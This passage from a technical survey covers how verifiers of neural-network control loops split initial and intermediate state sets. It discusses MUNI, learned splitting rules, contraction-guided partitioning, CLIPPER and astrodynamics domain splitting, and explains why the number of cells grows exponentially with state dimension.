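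The backward pass matters because there are so many candidates, and a trial split of each would require two runs. The Unicycle benchmark, which models a car, has four state variables, 50 time steps and a controller with 500 neurons. That makes 200 possible cuts of a state variable before the final time and up to 25,000 of a neuron.

On the competition benchmarks, MUNI always split a state rather than a neuron. Most of the relaxation error came from the plant, and the controllers were small by comparison. On Unicycle, only 7 of the 500 neurons were unstable in the initial pass.

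As the paper describes it, the score is the gradient alone, without the width of the range, so a narrow range with a steep gradient could outrank a wide one that contributes more to the bound. The gradient also measures sensitivity rather than relaxation error, so MUNI could still favour a variable like x₁ in the two-axis example. The paper's branching experiment compares cuts at any time step with cuts of the initial set only, and nobody has yet measured how much MUNI saves over splitting the longest side.

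### Learned rules

A verifier can also learn a splitting rule from earlier runs. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use reinforcement learning to train one for Marabou, a verifier for networks without a plant. Their rule splits neurons rather than inputs. At each step, it chooses which unstable neuron to split and which of the two cases to explore first, based on each neuron's bounds, the scores existing rules would give it, and the search's progress.

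Training starts by imitating the existing rules, then continues with the learned rule's own choices. The penalty for each choice is the number of splits that follow it in that branch, divided by the largest number that could have followed, so choices that settle a branch quickly have a penalty near zero. Training took about two hours and used about 5% of the queries, leaving the rest for testing.

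On the ACAS Xu safety properties, the learned rule left 23 queries unsolved after an hour, while the best fixed rule left 25. It also had the lowest average time, about 11.5 minutes compared with 12.9 for the fastest fixed rule. In a second test, Swisa and Katz checked whether small changes to an input could change the network's advice. The learned rule's average time was 5.9% lower than the best fixed rule's and 56% lower than the worst's. All the rules in these tests used the same method for the first three splits, so the differences come from later splits.

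An earlier learned rule, a graph neural network from 2020 that imitates strong branching, also splits neurons. Learning is less useful for choosing among input axes when there are only a few, because a verifier can try them all. It might still help a robot that checks the same controller many times a day from different initial sets, since what is learned from one check would carry over to the next.

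## Splitting again as trajectories spread

A partitioner also has to choose when to split. If it cuts the initial set into many cells at the start, the propagator has to process all of them at every step, including the early steps when a few larger cells would be accurate enough. Several methods therefore start with few cells and split them again as the computed sets grow.

### A loop that expands by a fifth

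Take a loop with one state variable, x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t), and an initial set of width 1. After 20 steps the set is 1.2^20, or about 38.3, wide. Suppose the propagator is accurate enough only on cells whose sets are at most 1 wide. An interval bounds this linear loop exactly at any width, so the limit represents the accuracy that a nonlinear loop would require. One cell-step is one run of the propagator on one cell for one step. To keep the arithmetic simple, the count allows fractions of a cell.

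| Step | Width of the whole set | Cells, all splits at the start | Cells, splits as the set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 38.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 38.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 38.3 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 15.4 | 38.3 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 38.3 | 38.3 |
| Cell-steps in total | | 767 | 224 |

Both strategies end with the same number of cells of the same width, but splitting late takes less than a third of the computation. More than half of its 224 cell-steps fall in the last four steps. When only whole cells produced by repeated bisection are counted, the totals are 1,280 cell-steps for splitting early and 310 for splitting late.

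Splitting late saves more computation over longer horizons. If the set grows by a factor g per step for T steps, splitting late reduces the computation by a factor of about T(g − 1)/g, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubles this factor. The saving also increases with the number of expanding variables. With two variables that both grow by a factor of 1.2 per step, splitting at the start takes about 29,400 cell-steps and splitting late takes about 4,800. If the loop contracts, the sets are widest at the start, and splitting late saves nothing.

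### The cost of waiting

In the example above, waiting to split does not loosen the result, because an interval describes the reachable set of a one-variable linear loop exactly. With two or more variables, the computed box usually contains states that the loop cannot reach. If a partitioner splits such a box, the new cells still contain the unreachable states, and the propagator carries them forward.

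For the double integrator with the controller u = −0.5p − v, the true set at step 1 is a slanted parallelogram that fills only 40% of the smallest box around it. The table compares four ways of using the propagator that fits a new box after every step. Each split halves a box along both axes.

| Method | Cell-steps | Position width, step 2 | Position width, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 3 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
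| Four cells from step 1 | 9 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Four cells from the start | 12 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Merge and split again before every step | 12 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| True reachable set | | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Splitting at step 1 does not tighten the position interval at step 2, because the four cells together still cover the whole box and their images span the same interval as the image of the box. The split helps at step 3, since the propagator fits four small boxes at step 2 instead of one large one. But even infinitely many cells at step 1 would reduce the width at step 3 only to 0.29, while infinitely many cells at the start would reduce it to the true 0.10.

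When a neural network is in the loop, a late split usually also tightens the linear bounds on the network, but only from the time of the split onward.

An algorithm can avoid the unreachable states by returning to an earlier time and splitting the set there. The greedy rule of Everett and colleagues bisects a cell of the initial set and runs the propagator again from time zero. This removes the excess that built up in the old sets, but it means recomputing every step.

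### Re-partitioning at every step

Jafarpour and colleagues never go back. Their algorithm divides the current set anew at each control update:

1. Draw the smallest box around the current set.
2. Divide the box uniformly into D_a cells and run CROWN on each to get linear bounds on the network.
3. Divide each cell into sub-cells, which reuse the linear bounds of the cell they came from.
4. Propagate every sub-cell to the next control update.
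5. Take the union of the results as the new current set and return to step 1.

The number of cells is the same at every update, so computing time grows only linearly with the horizon. Each division starts from the current box, so the cells also adjust to the size of the set. Unlike in the method of Xiang and colleagues, each sub-cell keeps its own bounds on the control while the plant moves.

Two levels of division make sense because running CROWN can take much longer than moving a box. For a network with k layers of N neurons, CROWN's running time grows in proportion to k²N³, so doubling the neurons per layer multiplies it by eight. Sub-cells reduce the excess from the plant without more calls to CROWN, but they don't reduce the error in the network bounds.

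The weakness is step 1, because the smallest box around the union fills in the gaps between the cells' sets and discards the information they held about the reachable set's shape. In the table above, merging and splitting before every step gives exactly the same widths as never splitting, with four times the computation. This holds for any discrete-time linear loop with exact linear bounds, because the box computed without splitting is already the tightest one around the image, and splitting and merging gives the same box again. Re-partitioning therefore reduces the errors that arise within one control interval, from the network's kinks and the plant's own motion, but not the wrapping between intervals.

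### Contraction-guided partitioning

The algorithm of Harapanahalli and colleagues goes back one control interval. It splits a cell only when its set is about to become too wide, and it keeps the resulting cells separate from then on.

The algorithm stores the cells in a tree. Each node holds a box, a flag that shows whether to run the network verifier on that box, and a list of children. The tree begins with a single node for the initial set. In every control interval, the algorithm applies the following procedure to this root node:

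1. If the node's flag is on, run CROWN on its box. Otherwise, use the linear bounds of the nearest node above it that has them.
2. If the node has children, apply the procedure to each child and go to step 7.
3. If the node is at the maximum depth, go to step 6. Otherwise, integrate the box over a fraction γ of the control interval.
4. Divide the width reached by the starting width to get a growth factor C. Estimate the width at the end of the interval as C^(1/γ) times the starting width.
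5. If the estimate exceeds the tolerance, discard the trial and return to the start of the interval. Halve the box along all n axes, attach the 2^n pieces as children, and go to step 2.
6. Integrate the box over the whole interval and store the result as the node's new box.
7. For a node with children, take the union of their sets as the reachable set, and store the smallest box around their final boxes as the node's new box.

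For example, let γ be 0.1 and the tolerance 0.2, and suppose a box of width 0.16 grows to 0.165 in the first tenth of the interval. Then C is about 1.031, and C^10 is about 1.36. The estimated final width is 0.218, so the algorithm returns to the start of the interval and splits.

The estimate assumes that the box keeps growing at the rate measured at the start of the interval. If growth speeds up later, a cell can end up wider than the tolerance, which makes the result looser but still sound. With γ = 1, the algorithm measures the true final width, but it must integrate over the full interval before it can reject a cell.

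The algorithm compares the width along each axis with a tolerance the user sets for that axis. An infinite tolerance exempts an axis from the test. A tolerance of zero on any axis makes the algorithm split immediately down to the maximum depth, which amounts to a uniform grid on the initial set. With very large tolerances on all axes, it never splits.

The test determines which cell to split and when, but not along which axis. Each split halves all n axes, including any with an infinite tolerance, even if only one axis exceeds its tolerance. For a vehicle with four state variables, every split therefore produces 16 child cells.

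### Separate limits for cells and verifier calls

The algorithm may create cells down to depth D_p of the tree but runs the network verifier only down to depth D_N. When a node shallower than D_N splits, the algorithm runs the verifier on its children instead. When a node at depth D_N splits, the algorithm keeps running the verifier on that node and uses the resulting bounds for its children.

For example, with four state variables, D_p = 2 and D_N = 1, a full tree has 256 cells but needs only 16 verifier calls per control interval. Raising D_N to 2 increases the calls to 256. In the error bound that Harapanahalli and colleagues prove, D_p controls the initial term r(0) and D_N controls the network-bound error ε.

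This sharing requires the merged box from step 7. In the next control interval, the algorithm runs CROWN on the merged box of a node at depth D_N. All the node's children lie inside that box, so the bounds are valid for each of them. The children continue from their own boxes, whereas re-partitioning restarts the propagator from the merged box and carries its unreachable corners forward. In the contraction-guided algorithm, the corners can only loosen the bounds on the network. The loosening could be considerable if the children drift far apart, because the merged box then covers much empty space between them.

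Returning to the start of the interval removes only the excess added during that interval. Any unreachable states already in the box remain in the children. The printed algorithm also has no way to remove children, so the number of cells never falls, even if the closed-loop system starts to contract.

Harapanahalli and colleagues show a tree grown for the double integrator with D_p = 10 and D_N = 2. The tree is deeper in some parts of the initial set than in others, and it deepens over time.

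### Results on a vehicle

Harapanahalli and colleagues tested the algorithm on a vehicle with four state variables: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. A network with two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons steers it towards the origin and around a circular obstacle, updating the control every 0.25 seconds. The analysis covers 1.25 seconds, or five control intervals. The initial set is 0.2 wide in each position coordinate and 0.02 wide in both heading and speed.

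The baseline splits only the initial set. Harapanahalli and colleagues credit it to Jafarpour and colleagues, although the algorithm printed in the Jafarpour paper re-partitions at every update. The adaptive runs use γ = 0.1 and place a tolerance only on the two position coordinates. Volume means the volume of the smallest four-dimensional box around the final computed set.

| D_p, D_N | Position tolerance | Runtime (s) | Volume |
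|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | Not adaptive | 1.851 | 1.988 |
| 2, 1 | 0.2 | 1.583 | 1.689 |
| 2, 1 | 0.25 | 1.243 | 1.846 |
| 2, 2 | Not adaptive | 4.274 | 0.803 |
| 2, 2 | 0.2 | 3.332 | 0.787 |
| 2, 2 | 0.25 | 2.636 | 0.986 |

With D_N = 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, adaptation made the analysis 14% faster and reduced the volume by 15%. In four dimensions, that narrows the set by only about 4% along each axis. With D_N = 2, the same tolerance cut the time by 22% and left the volume almost unchanged. The looser tolerance of 0.25 was faster still, but with D_N = 2 it increased the volume by 23%, from 0.803 to 0.986. The algorithm probably split cells too late there, left some unsplit, or both.

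The saving is smaller than the factor of 3.4 in the one-variable example, partly because the horizon has only five intervals. A tolerance of 0.2 also limits how long the algorithm can delay splitting, since the initial set is already 0.2 wide in position. Any predicted growth triggers a split in the first interval, so only the second level of splitting can come later.

The paper does not explain why splitting late can give a smaller volume than splitting at the start. One possible reason is that cells cut at the start accumulate excess width and begin to overlap. Cells cut from a box later lie side by side, so they are narrower at that moment and give tighter bounds on the network afterwards.

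The choice of D_N had a much larger effect than adaptation. Without adaptation, raising D_N from 1 to 2 reduced the volume by 60% but took 2.3 times as long. If the baseline makes the full number of verifier calls, the extra 1,200 calls took about 2 milliseconds each. Sharing network bounds between cells saves time, but on this vehicle it loses much of the tightness that splitting could provide.

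### Splitting intermediate states in CLIPPER

Contraction-guided partitioning splits a cell when its reachable set is wide, whether or not the width affects the property being verified. CLIPPER, a verifier that *Closing the Loop* introduced in September 2026, instead splits at later times as part of a branch-and-bound search for a proof.

In CLIPPER's graph of all time steps, a subproblem consists of a box of initial states and disturbances, a list of limits on state variables at later times, and a list of limits on the inputs of individual neurons. The search works as follows:

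1. Replace the nonlinear terms of the plant with linear bounds, and start with one subproblem that covers all trajectories.
2. Take a subproblem and compute bounds on the quantity that the property concerns.
3. If the bounds prove the property, discard the subproblem. If the search finds a trajectory that violates it, stop and return that trajectory.
4. Otherwise, choose the split with the highest MUNI score, add the two resulting subproblems to the list, and return to step 2.
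5. When the list is empty, the property holds for every trajectory.

A split at an intermediate time does not divide the initial set. For example, CLIPPER can require the vehicle's heading at step 15 to be at most 0.5 in one subproblem and at least 0.5 in the other. Every trajectory satisfies at least one of the two conditions, so the proof still covers all of them. This split tightens the bounds on every term of the plant that uses the heading at step 15 and narrows the range of inputs to the controller at that step.

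Linear bounds on a curve are valid only over the range for which CLIPPER computed them. On [0, 1], for example, the line x lies above the curve x², but at x = 1.5 the line is at 1.5 and the curve at 2.25. If CLIPPER splits the set of states at step 15 into two cells, bounds fitted to one cell's sets may not hold for trajectories through the other. Bounds fitted to the undivided problem's sets would hold for both cells but would be unnecessarily loose. CLIPPER therefore restarts from each cell separately. It steps forward from the cell using plain boxes to find the range of states at each later time, then fits new linear bounds to those ranges and runs a backward pass over the remaining steps. The specification must hold for every cell.

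CLIPPER bounds the plant's nonlinear terms on a grid. If the value that divides a set does not fall on a grid line, CLIPPER widens each half to the nearest grid line, so the two halves overlap. This is sound, but CLIPPER analyses the states in the overlap twice.

Waiting to split has the same drawback here, because the cells at step 15 divide a computed box that may include unreachable states. CLIPPER limits this problem by using the step-by-step computation only as a first attempt. If the specification check fails at some step, CLIPPER bounds several steps jointly.

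To measure the benefit of intermediate splits, *Closing the Loop* compares CLIPPER with a version that can split only the initial set. Both versions keep splitting until they have 96 children. The benchmarks are the Unicycle car model and Attitude Control, in which three torques control the orientation of a rigid body with six state variables over 30 steps.

| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Time (s) | Final volume |
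|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Initial set only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | Any time step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude Control | Initial set only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude Control | Any time step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

With splits at any time step, the final sets were 1.4 times smaller by volume on Unicycle, which has four dimensions, and 1.7 times smaller on Attitude Control, which has six. This makes the sets 8% to 9% narrower per axis.

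The runs with intermediate splits took 25% longer on Unicycle and 15% longer on Attitude Control, and the paper does not compare the two versions at equal time. On Attitude Control, the extra time would have allowed about 15% more cells in the version that splits only the initial set. Spread evenly over six axes, those extra cells would make each cell only about 2% narrower, which would hardly have reduced the difference between the two versions' results. On Unicycle, 25% more cells over four axes would make each cell about 5% narrower, and the outcome is harder to predict.

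The result also differs from the simple timing example, where both strategies ended with cells of the same width and splitting late saved computation in the early steps. CLIPPER's comparison instead fixes the number of children, so splitting late produces tighter sets rather than a shorter running time.

### Automatic domain splitting in astrodynamics

Astronomers face the same choice of when to split. They know an asteroid's position and velocity only within some uncertainty, and a close pass by a planet can stretch a small set of possible states along much of the orbit. *Propagation of large uncertainty sets in orbital dynamics by automatic domain splitting* (Wittig, Di Lizia and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that splits such a set during the computation.

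The method represents the state at time t as a Taylor polynomial of fixed order n in the initial state. This polynomial is exact at time zero, when the two states are the same, but it becomes less accurate along the orbit as the true relationship between them grows more nonlinear. Wittig and colleagues argue that splitting at the start would waste computing time, because it would repeat the early integration for many small sets when one polynomial would be accurate enough.

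The method monitors the polynomial as follows:

1. For each order from 0 to n, add up the absolute values of the coefficients.
2. Fit an exponential curve to these sums and use it to estimate the size of the missing terms of order n + 1.
3. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, pause the integration. Make the same estimate for each variable separately and select the variable with the largest missing terms.
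4. Halve the range of that variable, rewrite the polynomial around the centre of each half, and continue with the two polynomials separately.

The curve uses all the orders because the last one alone can give a misleading estimate of the error. For example, the Taylor series of sine around zero has no even-order terms, so if the last order were even, its term would be zero and the error would look like zero too.

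This rule chooses the axis by error rather than sensitivity. A variable that enters the result only linearly has no missing terms, so the method does not split along it, however strongly it affects the result. The sensitivity score used for neural networks can waste splits on such a variable.

Halving the range also reduces the error much more for a high-order polynomial than for linear bounds. For a polynomial of order 9 in one variable, halving the range reduces the truncation error by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. With linear bounds, the factor is about four for smooth functions and two at a ReLU's kink.

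Rewriting the polynomial adds no new truncation error, and the method never encloses the state in a box. Each polynomial still refers to a definite part of the initial set, so a late split does not add unreachable corners. But splitting late still has a drawback, because the two new polynomials keep any error that the old one had accumulated, which, as Wittig and colleagues point out, "cannot be undone".

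Their first example is a body on an elongated orbit around the Sun, with polynomials of order 14 and a deliberately large initial uncertainty. One polynomial was enough for the first 0.90 revolutions, but there were three after 0.96 revolutions, 15 after 2.25, and 23 at the end, after 2.81. Most of the splits happened near the body's closest approach to the Sun, where its motion is most nonlinear. Starting with the same 23 pieces would have required at least 2.8 times as much integration, judging by the number of polynomials at the reported times. It would also have required knowing those pieces in advance.

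They then varied the threshold on a slightly shorter run and compared the polynomials with direct simulations started from the centre, the corners and 100 random points of each piece.

| Threshold | Polynomials | Time (s) | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 12 | 17.9 | 3.3 × 10⁻² |
| 10⁻⁵ | 17 | 28.4 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 31 | 49.2 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 55 | 84.2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

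Making the threshold a million times smaller increased the number of polynomials less than fivefold. But the final error was between 22 and 96 times the threshold in all the settings tested. The threshold limits the error estimated at any one moment, while errors from before each split carry over. A user therefore has to set the threshold well below the error allowed at the end.

Automatic domain splitting estimates the truncation error instead of bounding it, so it does not produce an over-approximation. The difference matters in the paper's main application, tracking the asteroid Apophis, which passes close to Earth in April 2029. By 2036, the uncertainty in one direction grows by a factor of 40,000. An earlier tool, COSY VI, splits in a similar way but computes rigorous bounds, and it could follow the asteroid only until shortly after the 2029 encounter. Proving that a neural feedback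 loop is safe requires rigorous bounds, so the efficiency of automatic domain splitting does not carry over directly.

The method is still used for trajectory problems. *Single-Impulse Reachable Set in Arbitrary Dynamics Using Polynomials* (2025) applies it to the set of states that a spacecraft can reach with one engine burn. Losacco, Fossà and Armellin (2023), in *A low-order automatic domain splitting approach for nonlinear uncertainty mapping*, use only second-order polynomials and split whenever the motion becomes too nonlinear. They also recombine pieces when the nonlinearity decreases, for instance after a close approach. The contraction-guided algorithm never recombines pieces, although doing so would often be useful when the controller pulls trajectories together.

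## Why the number of cells grows exponentially with state dimension

A box with sides of width w contains (w/h)^n cells of width h, where n is the number of state variables. For a propagator of convergence order p, the excess width is proportional to h^p. If N is the number of cells, then h = w · N^(−1/n), so the excess is proportional to

N^(−p/n)

Halving the excess therefore multiplies the number of cells by 2^(n/p).

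| State variables | Factor for order 1 | Factor for order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 8 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 |

The order-1 column applies to any propagator that encloses the state in a new box at every step, because of the wrapping effect. A higher order reduces the growth but does not stop it. With 12 state variables, keeping the factor to 4 would require a propagator of order 6.

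A state dimension of twelve is realistic, since a full model of a quadrotor has three variables each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. The next table gives the computing time for a uniform grid if each cell takes one millisecond.

| State variables | Four pieces per axis | Ten pieces per axis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 cells, 0.02 seconds | 100 cells, 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 256 cells, 0.3 seconds | 10,000 cells, 10 seconds |
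| 6 | 4,096 cells, 4 seconds | 1 million cells, 17 minutes |
| 12 | 16.8 million cells, 4.7 hours | 10^12 cells, 32 years |

For the quadrotor, splitting each axis into ten pieces instead of four makes the cells only 2.5 times narrower but produces about 60,000 times as many. A thousand processors would cut the running time from 32 years to 12 days, but halving the cell width once more would raise it to more than a century.

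Algorithms that halve every axis at once, such as the contraction-guided algorithm of Harapanahalli and colleagues, reach these numbers quickly. With 12 state variables, a single split would produce 4,096 child cells, and a full tree of depth two would have the 16.8 million cells in the table.

Without splitting, the propagator can handle many more variables. Everett and colleagues used theirs to compute reachable sets for a model of part of the International Space Station with 270 state variables in about 25 seconds. Cutting each of the 270 axes once would give 2^270 cells, or about 10^81. The researchers describe partitioning as most useful when the input set is "large but of low dimension".

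### A limit for methods that only simulate

A uniform grid wastes many cells, but for methods that rely only on simulations of the control loop, the exponential growth is inherent in the problem.

Let f(x) be the quantity of interest, such as the lowest altitude that a vehicle reaches when it starts from state x. The method can evaluate f at any state it chooses. It also knows a Lipschitz constant L for f, with distance measured as the largest difference along any axis. Nesterov (2012), in *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization*, shows that finding the minimum of such a function to within an error e can take about

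(Lw / 2e)^n

evaluations. He states the result for a box of width 1, and the proof is short:

1. Divide the box into k^n equal cells, each of width w/k.
2. Suppose that every evaluation returns zero.
3. If the method makes fewer than k^n evaluations, it leaves at least one cell untouched.
4. A function that is zero outside this cell and dips to −Lw/(2k) at its centre agrees with every evaluation, and it changes no faster than L allows.
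5. The method therefore cannot tell whether the minimum is zero or −Lw/(2k).

Setting Lw/(2k) equal to e gives k = Lw/(2e), from which the formula follows. Choosing the states cleverly does not help, because every evaluation returns the same value and so provides no information about where the dip might be. Evaluating f at the centre of every cell of a uniform grid achieves the same accuracy with the same number of evaluations, so Nesterov concludes that the grid is optimal in the worst case. For L = 1, w = 1 and e = 0.05, the formula gives 10^n evaluations, or a trillion for 12 state variables, as shown in the table.

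The same argument works for smooth functions. With a limit on the curvature instead of the slope, the depth of a dip that fits inside a cell is proportional to the square of the cell width. The exponent then falls from n to n/2, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with n.

In a closed loop, L also tends to grow with the horizon. Zhang and colleagues, whose tool DeepNNC treats the loop as a black box, prove that during one control interval of length δ the distance between two trajectories grows by a factor of at most

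(L_u L_n δ + 1) · e^(L_x δ)

where e is now the base of the natural logarithm. L_x and L_u limit how strongly the plant's rate of change responds to the state and to the control, and L_n is the network's Lipschitz constant. If all three are 1 and δ is 0.1, the factor is 1.22 per interval and about 7 after ten intervals. Using 7 instead of 1 for L multiplies the number of evaluations by about 50 with two state variables, and by about 15 billion with 12.

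DeepNNC can stop after fewer evaluations than Nesterov's formula requires, because it relies on an estimate of L that may be too low. The limit applies fully to ReachLipBnB's search, which uses a certified L and the values at the cells' centres.

### Methods that read the weights

Nesterov's argument does not apply to a propagator such as CROWN. The argument relies on being able to add a dip wherever the method has not sampled, but a network's weights determine the function before the analysis starts. If the weights are all zero, for example, the output is constant, and CROWN proves this in one pass over the whole box. A method that only samples the output, given no other information than a positive Lipschitz constant L, would have to check every cell for a dip.

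A different limit applies to methods that use the network's weights. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying a ReLU network is coNP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Verifying a closed loop is at least as hard, because if the plant copies the control input into a state variable, checking that variable after one step is the same as checking the network.

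This kind of hardness could come from the number of neurons, layers or inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025) separates these factors. It starts from the obvious exact method, which lists every region where the network is affine and finds the maximum on each. A single hidden layer of 50 neurons gives at most 1,276 regions for two inputs, about 18 million for six and about 172 billion for 12. In general, a network with n inputs and d hidden layers of m neurons has at most on the order of m^(dn) regions.

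Froese and colleagues prove that this brute-force method is essentially the best possible, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed but unproved conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. Their proof turns another hard problem into a verification problem. The hard problem is to find k vertices, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another in a graph whose vertices have k colours. They construct a network with one hidden layer whose output is positive for some input exactly when such a group exists. The network's input dimension is proportional to k, so a verifier whose running time depended only mildly on input dimension would also find these groups faster than the hypothesis allows.

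Reading the weights therefore removes the dependence on the accuracy e, but in the worst case the exponential dependence on n remains. Trained controllers can be far from the worst case. The number of unstable neurons on a given cell limits how many combinations of active and inactive neurons are possible there. A network with seven unstable neurons, as in the controller for the Unicycle benchmark, has at most 2^7 = 128 combinations, however many inputs it has.

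A long horizon can cause exponential growth even with one state variable, because joining the loop to itself over T steps makes a network with T times as many layers. Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether the output can be positive is NP-hard for a single input if the number of layers can grow. For example, the loop

x(t+1) = 2 ReLU(x(t)) − 4 ReLU(x(t) − 0.5)

folds the interval [0, 1] in half at each step and stretches it back to full width. After 20 steps, the state is a zigzag function of the initial state with about a million straight pieces.

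### What adaptive splitting saves

Nesterov's worst case is a function that is flat apart from one dip. On other functions, an adaptive partitioner can keep large cells wherever f is far from its extreme value. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, work out how much this can save a method that only evaluates f. To certify the maximum M to within e, the number of evaluations must be roughly proportional to the integral of

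1 / (M − f(x) + e)^n

over the box. At a state where f is well below M, a wide cell is enough to rule out a hidden peak above M + e. The width can be about (M − f(x) + e)/L, and the integral adds up the number of such cells per unit of volume. How fast it grows depends on the shape of f near its maximum:

| Shape near the maximum | Growth as e shrinks | Effect of a ten times smaller e, 12 variables |
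|---|---|---|
| Flat | e^(−n) | 10^12 times as many evaluations |
| Rounded, like −x² | e^(−n/2) | 10^6 times as many |
| Pointed, like −\|x\| | log(1/e) | A fixed number of extra evaluations |

Every split halved the gap in the earlier search for the minimum of |x − 0.35| because that minimum is pointed. When a maximum is rounded, adaptive splitting halves the exponent in the number of cells.

The result of Bachoc and colleagues holds up to a logarithmic factor and constants that depend exponentially on n. It also assumes that the method uses an L above the smallest valid one, as nearly all methods do. The number of evaluations then grows like L^n, so with 12 state variables, doubling L multiplies it by about 4,096. Even exact knowledge of f would not allow a method to certify the maximum with fewer evaluations, because the certificate must hold for every function that agrees with the samples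 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

Branch and bound with a propagator runs into a similar difficulty, which Du and Kearfott named the cluster problem in 1994. The search discards distant cells early but accumulates a large number of tiny cells around the maximum. Suppose f has a rounded maximum M inside the box, with curvature λ. At a distance r from the maximum, f is about λr²/2 below M. The propagator's upper bound on a cell of width h can be too high by K·h^p, so the search can discard the cell only if λr²/2 is larger than this. It has to keep every cell within the distance

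r = √(2K h^p / λ)

The number of these cells is roughly proportional to (r/h)^n, which is

(2K/λ)^(n/2) · h^(−n(1 − p/2))

With order 1, the second factor is h^(−n/2). For six state variables and cells 0.01 wide in a box of width 1, this factor is 10^6, while the full grid has 10^12 cells. With order 2, the exponent is zero, so the number of remaining cells doesn't depend on h.

That number can still be very large because of the first factor, as Wechsung, Schaber and Barton (2013), in *The cluster problem revisited*, show. For order 2 and a maximum at the centre of a cell, their theorem gives these upper limits on the number of cells needed to cover the region that the search cannot discard:

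| Propagator's constant K | 4 variables | 6 variables | 12 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to λ/8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| λ/8 to λ/4 | 9 | 13 | 25 |
| λ/4 to 3λ/8 | 33 | 73 | 289 |
| 4λ | 768 | 16,384 | 117 million |

The last entry somewhat overstates the problem, since a direct count of the cells in a grid centred on the maximum gives about 27 million. But the table shows that two propagators with the same convergence order can differ by a factor of millions in the number of cells they leave. A propagator with K below λ/8 avoids the cluster problem completely.

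K also tends to grow with n, because every axis adds its own error. Wechsung and colleagues work this out for αBB, a method that makes a function convex by adding a quadratic term for each axis. If α is the largest coefficient of these terms, K can be as large as αn/4. Ruling out the exponential case then requires α to be at most 9λ/n, a limit that shrinks as n grows.

### Maxima at corners and kinks

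The cluster problem is milder when f falls off linearly on all sides of its maximum. If f drops by s for each unit of distance, a propagator of order 1 leaves only the cells within about K·h/s of the maximum. The number of these cells is on the order of (K/s)^n, which does not depend on h. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) shows that bounds of order 1 can be enough when constraints fix the location of the optimum, and cites an earlier result for optima at kinks.

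Both situations are common in neural feedback loops. If the plant is linear and the network uses ReLUs, each coordinate of the next state is a piecewise linear function of the current state. If that function has a single highest point, the point lies at a corner of the box or where kinks meet, and the function falls off linearly around it. Smooth activations and smooth nonlinear terms in the plant, such as those describing a car's turning motion, can produce rounded maxima inside the box, where the search needs a propagator of order 2.

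The position of the maximum relative to the cells matters too. A maximum at a corner of the initial box lies in only one cell, but a maximum at the exact centre lies in all 2^n cells once the partitioner has bisected every axis (4,096 cells with 12 state variables), and the search cannot discard any of them. Kannan and Barton mention two techniques, back-boxing and epsilon-inflation, that can place a box around a known optimum so that the optimum does not lie on a shared boundary.

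### Bounding one direction or describing the whole set

Adaptive splitting saves computation in the search for one extreme value at a time. A box around the reachable set of a system with n state variables needs 2n such searches at each time step, or 24 for 12 state variables. A polytope with more faces needs one search per face. In experiments by Everett and colleagues, computing time grew only linearly with the number of faces, and the sets became tighter as faces were added.

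However, no convex shape can follow a reachable set that bends around an obstacle. If a proof depends on the bend, the union of the cells' sets has to be tight along the whole surface of the reachable set, not only at its extreme points. If no two initial states lead to the same final state, states on the surface of the initial set end up on the surface of the reachable set, and interior states end up inside it. The partitioner can then leave large cells in the interior, but it needs small cells across the whole surface. The number of surface cells grows like (w/h)^(n−1), so the exponent drops only from n to n−1.

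Analyzing only the cells that touch the surface of the initial set saves almost nothing in high dimensions, because nearly every cell touches it. With ten pieces per axis, 36% of the cells touch the surface for two state variables, 74% for six and 93% for 12. With four pieces per axis and 12 variables, only 4,096 of the 16.8 million cells are in the interior.

With six state variables and ten pieces per axis, covering the surface takes about 738,000 cells. Finding one rounded extreme with a first-order propagator leaves on the order of 10³ cells. A property that depends on a single direction, such as staying above a minimum altitude, can therefore be provable even when the state has too many dimensions to approximate the whole reachable set accurately.

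### Which axes count

The n in these formulas is often smaller than the number of state variables, because a variable that starts at an exactly known value has no range to split. This is why the 15 × 15 grid on the navigation benchmark has 225 cells rather than the 50,625 that 15 pieces on all four axes would give.

An uncertain axis may also need no cuts. Suppose the excess width is the sum of a contribution from each axis, and cutting an axis into k pieces divides its contribution by k. For a given total excess, the number of cells is smallest when every axis that the partitioner cuts ends up contributing the same amount. An axis that already contributes less than this can stay whole.

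For example, if four axes contribute 1, 1, 0.05 and 0.05 to the excess, cutting each of the first two into five pieces lowers the total to 0.5 with 25 cells. A uniform grid with five pieces on all four axes would have 625. Lowering the total to 0.05 takes 80 pieces on each of the first two axes and four on each of the others, or 102,400 cells. The problem is effectively two-dimensional at the looser tolerance and four-dimensional at the tighter one, so the tenfold reduction in the excess multiplies the number of cells by about 4,100, instead of the 100 that two dimensions alone would give.

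The vehicle studied by Harapanahalli and colleagues has a similar imbalance, because its initial set is much wider in position than in heading and speed (measured in each variable's own units). Halving only the two position axes would reduce a full tree of depth two from 256 cells to 16, but it would leave the uncertainty in heading and speed undivided.

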